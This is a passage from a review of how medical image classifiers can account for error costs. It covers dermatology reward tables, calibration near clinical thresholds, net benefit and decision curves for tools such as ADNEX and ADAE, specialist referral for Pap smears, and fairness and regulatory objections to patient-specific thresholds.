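These results show that costs matter, but not that they belong in training, because the first network's outputs were not adjusted for costs. In a separate, fairer comparison, Barata and colleagues applied probability thresholds to those outputs without retraining the network. Ten experts supplied both the thresholds and the reward tables. When the only choices were to dismiss or excise, the thresholds found 85.4% of melanomas and the model trained on rewards found 82.5%, a difference that could be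 due to chance. When local treatment was also possible, the model trained on rewards mismanaged 13.4% of 307 malignant or precancerous lesions, compared with 5.2% for thresholds and 21.8% for acting on the most probable diagnosis. These percentages leave out harmless lesions, so part of the advantage of thresholds may have come from treating more lesions needlessly.

Training on rewards gave better results in the last test, which covered 7,375 lesions on 524 high-risk patients, most of whom had many moles. The lesions included 55 early melanomas.

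| Policy | Melanomas excised | Patients losing more than three harmless lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most probable diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Model trained on rewards | 34 | 23 |

The model trained on rewards also assigned 11 more melanomas to monitoring, along with 3,045 harmless lesions. However, it had two advantages unrelated to error costs. It compared each lesion with the patient's other lesions, and it was trained on patients from this group. The first network was trained on HAM10000, where one image in nine was a melanoma, compared with one in 134 here. Its training also gave rare classes extra weight, which distorts the outputs that the thresholds apply to. A fair test would give the first network the same information and calibrate it before applying the thresholds.

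Barata and colleagues included only doctors' valuations and name the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation.

### Calibrating where the thresholds lie

The probability threshold for acting on a suspicious skin lesion is usually well below 0.5, so errors in outputs above 0.5 rarely change what a doctor does. For *Calibrating Where It Matters*, McKenna and Carse (2024) trained two networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using images from the 2019 ISIC competition, and set aside a fifth of the images for temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature using only the set-aside images with a malignancy output below 0.5, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses all of them.

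Temperature scaling never moves an output across 0.5, so this set of images stays the same at every temperature. Choosing images by their output also doesn't bias the fit because, unlike choosing them by diagnosis, it doesn't change the frequency of cancer at each output.

| Network | Correction | ECE below 0.5 | ECE at 0.5 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B7 | None | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| EfficientNet B7 | Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.014 |
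| EfficientNet B7 | Fitted below 0.5 only | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| ResNet101 | None | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| ResNet101 | Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| ResNet101 | Fitted below 0.5 only | 0.015 | 0.017 |

For EfficientNet, the restricted fit reduced the error for outputs below 0.5 slightly more than ordinary scaling did, but reduced the error for outputs above 0.5 only about three fifths as much. That is worthwhile for a doctor who would refer every patient with an output above 0.5 anyway. For outputs above 0.5, McKenna and Carse suggest reporting only that "malignant is more probable than benign". For ResNet, the two corrections were too close to tell apart.

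Most of the gain came from temperature scaling, and the restriction added only 0.002. McKenna and Carse measured calibration but not the cost of decisions, so we don't know whether any patient would have received different treatment. An average error of 0.006 could still be serious for a doctor with a threshold of 0.01. About 37% of the lesions in McKenna and Carse's classes are malignant or precancerous, according to Zhuang and colleagues' count of the competition images. A clinic with fewer cancers would therefore also need the base-rate correction. The idea behind the method is still useful because it requires only a rough range for the threshold, not exact costs.

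### Net benefit and decision curves

Decision curve analysis is a standard way for medical researchers to judge a model when people disagree about the threshold. It starts from a person's preferences. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the two choices are equally good for him, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

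For n patients and a threshold t, let TP be the number of sick patients the model selects for treatment and FP the number of healthy ones. The net benefit is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a needless treatment relative to the harm of a missed case. At t = 0.2 it is 1/4, so four needless biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use ADNEX as a case study in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which surgeons can use to choose between extensive and conservative surgery. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Using the commonly recommended threshold of 10% means counting the benefit of finding one cancer as equal to the harm of nine unnecessary extensive operations.

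| Policy | Women with cancer who get extensive surgery | Women without cancer who get it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Extensive surgery for all | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Extensive surgery for none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with giving every woman the larger operation, using ADNEX spares 296 women that operation but misses 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided. This leaves a net gain of 116 operations avoided, or 13 per 100 women.

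Net benefit is the expected cost from earlier in a different form. If a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, the average cost is

(1 − t) · (base rate − net benefit),

so at any given threshold the policy with the highest net benefit has the lowest cost.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. When clinicians from several countries discussed ADNEX, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating all or none of the women throughout that range, so the clinicians could agree to use the model even though their thresholds differed.

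The curve also shows errors that don't affect the AUC. Dividing all of ADNEX's outputs by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but every woman's output would fall below every threshold in the range, so the net benefit would drop to zero. ADNEX underestimated the risk in this group, where 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. With error costs of nine to one, the best cut-off on its raw outputs was therefore 6% instead of 10%.

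Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, used a decision curve for melanoma. Dermatologists had chosen 603 lesions for biopsy, of which 95 were melanomas. Before the biopsies, they saw the score of an open-source network called ADAE and recorded whether they would still go ahead. They would have skipped 171 lesions without melanoma and four melanomas. At a threshold of 5%, one missed melanoma counts as much as 19 needless biopsies, so the four count as 76. This leaves a net reduction of 95 needless biopsies, or about 16 per 100 lesions. By these counts, biopsying every lesion is better only for people who would accept more than about 43 needless biopsies to find one melanoma. Every lesion was biopsied regardless of the dermatologists' answers, and they might have been more careful if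 a patient's treatment had depended on those answers.

Decision curves mislead if one side of the comparison doesn't supply probabilities. *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions* compares a network called Mel*AI*noma with opticians who judged images of spots at the back of the eye. At a threshold of 30%, the network had a net benefit of 0.1 and the opticians −0.1, which is worse than referring nobody. But the opticians' "probability" for each image was the share of them who would refer the patient. A spot that 40% of opticians would refer doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being a melanoma. Each optician had already applied a threshold, perhaps a low one, so part of the opticians' poor result may come from how the study used their votes.

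The curve also assumes the same mix of patients at every threshold. If mostly old and frail patients have a threshold of 17%, the net benefit at 17% should be calculated from patients like them, and a model may do worse for them than for the whole group. An analyst who knows each patient's threshold can avoid this problem by adding up the error costs patient by patient.

### What should a study report?

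Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025). For most studies, they recommend the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the outputs for patients with and without the disease.

Van Calster and colleagues warn against accuracy and similar measures because a model with the correct probabilities can score worse on them than a model with wrong ones. When they corrected ADNEX's outputs with a form of Platt scaling, log loss and the Brier score improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. A researcher choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore have kept the worse probabilities. Accuracy fell because the corrected model sent more women for extensive surgery, including more without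 cancer, which is the right choice if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary extensive surgery.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends measures for image analysis according to the medical problem. Its list, which a panel of experts agreed on, includes expected cost, a generalisation of accuracy that allows errors to have different costs. The paper notes that many people in biomedical imaging don't know this measure. Expected cost suits the skin-lesion matrix above better than net benefit does, because it can handle more than two diagnoses and more than two actions.

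Researchers should also choose the range of thresholds before they see the results, or they could pick the range that makes their model look best. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows its decision curve from 5% to 95%, but bases its conclusions on a prespecified range of 5% to 30%.

### Scores that are not probabilities

A doctor can't use personal thresholds if the software doesn't report a probability. ADAE, for example, gives each lesion a negative score, and a score closer to zero means the lesion is more suspicious. The scores come with a cut-off meant to catch 95% of melanomas.

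Seeing these scores improved the dermatologists' ranking of the lesions but made their average risk estimate less accurate. The AUC of their probability estimates rose from 0.780 to 0.816. Their average estimate rose from 20% to 24%, further above the 16% of lesions that were melanomas.

A risk category gives a woman's place in a ranking, and a clinic needs its own base rate of cancer to turn that into a probability. Suppose a mammography program sorts women into ten equal groups by score, and six women in every 1,000 have cancer. If 80% of the cancers are in the top group, "Category 10", a woman in that group has a 4.8% chance of cancer. At a clinic where cancer is twice as common, a woman in the top group has a 9.6% chance if the program sorts equally well there.

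### Referring an image to a human

A system can also pass difficult images to a specialist. Most such systems refer a case when the network's confidence is low, which makes sense only if all errors are equally bad. Zhao and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence is enough for someone who can answer "I don't know" at a fixed cost, provided that every wrong answer has the same cost.

Referral to a specialist is one more row in the cost matrix. Suppose a cervical smear has probability p of being abnormal, a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 2, and review by a specialist who is always right costs 0.5. Clearing the smear automatically has the lowest expected cost when 100p is below 0.5, that is, when p is below 0.005. Reporting it as abnormal without review has the lowest expected cost when 2(1 − p) is below 0.5, that is, when p is above 0.75. Smears with p between these thresholds should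 go to the specialist.

A rule that refers smears for review when confidence is below 0.9 works badly with these costs. It clears a smear with a 5% probability of abnormality because the confidence in "normal" is 0.95. Clearing that smear has an expected cost of 5, compared with 0.5 for review. The rule also refers a smear with an 80% probability of abnormality, although reporting it as abnormal without review would have a slightly lower expected cost.

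Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested confidence-based referral on 917 images of cervical cells. They compared the better of two networks with an ensemble that averaged both. The ensemble made no errors in its most confident 72.8% of predictions, while the single network's error-free share was 18.3%. But the ensemble had a higher ECE, 0.034 against 0.025, and when both had to classify every image, it missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network missed 10.

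The ensemble was therefore better at placing its errors among the uncertain cases but worse at estimating the probability of an error. A laboratory that fixes the share of smears its specialists review may prefer the ensemble, but a laboratory that sets a cut-off from error costs, like the 0.005 above, needs accurate probabilities. The 72.8% is also an optimistic estimate, because finding the point just before the first error requires knowing the right answers. Nearly three quarters of these cells were abnormal, whereas almost all smears in a screening programme are normal.

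Specialists also make mistakes. In Barata and colleagues' study, dermatologists working without help missed more than a third of the melanomas. The cost of referral should include those misses. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) studies systems that estimate how likely the human expert is to be right about each image. It reports that an earlier method based on softmax gave miscalibrated estimates, and that training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option improved the estimates without lowering accuracy. On HAM10000, the new method also assessed risk more accurately.

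### Objections to patient-specific costs

The clinicians who discussed ADNEX proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so some thought a missed cancer was 19 times as bad as a needless operation and others only 1.5 times. Using one threshold for everyone still means choosing a valuation and applying it to every patient, and a cut-off of 0.5 treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. The disagreement affects only women whose probability of cancer is between 5% and 40%, because all the proposed thresholds lead to the same decision for everyone else. Within that range, the doctor needs to know only whether the patient's threshold is above or below her probability. Many patients can answer a question like "Would you want this removed if one in twenty such spots were cancer?", though their answers may depend on how the doctor puts it.

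Setting costs by patient may also be unfair. A hospital could decide that a missed cancer matters less in an old person, or in someone who can't pay, and hide that decision inside a threshold. Whether this is fair depends on whose costs the hospital counts. A risk of bleeding, a short life expectancy and a dislike of surgery all affect what the patient gains or loses, and ignoring them would expose the 88-year-old to an operation that is probably bad for him. Using the patient's income or insurance has no such justification. Fairness is harder to judge when operations are scarce, because the hospital then has to compare harms between patients instead of weighing them for one patient. Writing the costs down at least lets other people challenge them, and Barata and colleagues see this openness as a benefit of reward tables.

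Even a single threshold doesn't treat all patients alike. At the cut-off that Marchetti and colleagues fixed in advance, ADAE found 97% of melanomas in both younger patients (under 65) and older ones. But it correctly cleared 46% of the other lesions in the younger group and only 24% in the older group, so older patients would have had many more needless biopsies. The possibility of unfairness therefore seems a better argument for restricting which costs count than for giving everyone the same threshold. Whichever approach a hospital chooses, it should check calibration separately for groups such as older patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe such checks as a way to assess fairness.

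Regulators may prefer a single operating point because it is easier to validate. A study can set one cut-off in advance and test it, whereas checking probabilities over a range of thresholds requires far more cases. Marchetti and colleagues set a cut-off intended to catch 95% of melanomas, and ADAE caught 96.8%. But the share of other lesions that ADAE correctly cleared ranged from 0% to 45% across the five dermatologists who enrolled most of the lesions, because they chose different kinds of lesions for biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues add that a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in decision theory, because it can imply very different thresholds in different populations. A regulator could instead approve a model for a stated range of thresholds, say 2% to 20%, and require evidence of calibration and net benefit within it. Doctors could then choose any threshold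 in that range without a new approval.

The base rate of disease differs between hospitals, so a probability that is right at one will be wrong at another. This last objection also applies to a fixed cut-off. Godau and colleagues trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration worsened as the class frequencies moved away from those in the development data, and cut-offs tuned on that data were no longer the best. Temperature scaling alone didn't fix this. When they also fitted a constant for each class and weighted the held-out cases by the new hospital's base rates, the calibration error stayed close to zero, and the expected cost fell by 25% on average compared with the uncorrected networks. The correction needed no labelled images from the new hospital and still worked when the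 base rates used were slightly wrong. The follow-up paper, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that a hospital can estimate these rates reliably from its own data.

These experiments changed only the class frequencies and counted every error as equally costly. In skin screening, where the ISIC test set had one melanoma in 3,744 spots, the imbalance is hundreds of times greater than any in the experiments, and the harmless spots look different too. Godau and colleagues call a further check on data from the new hospital indispensable.
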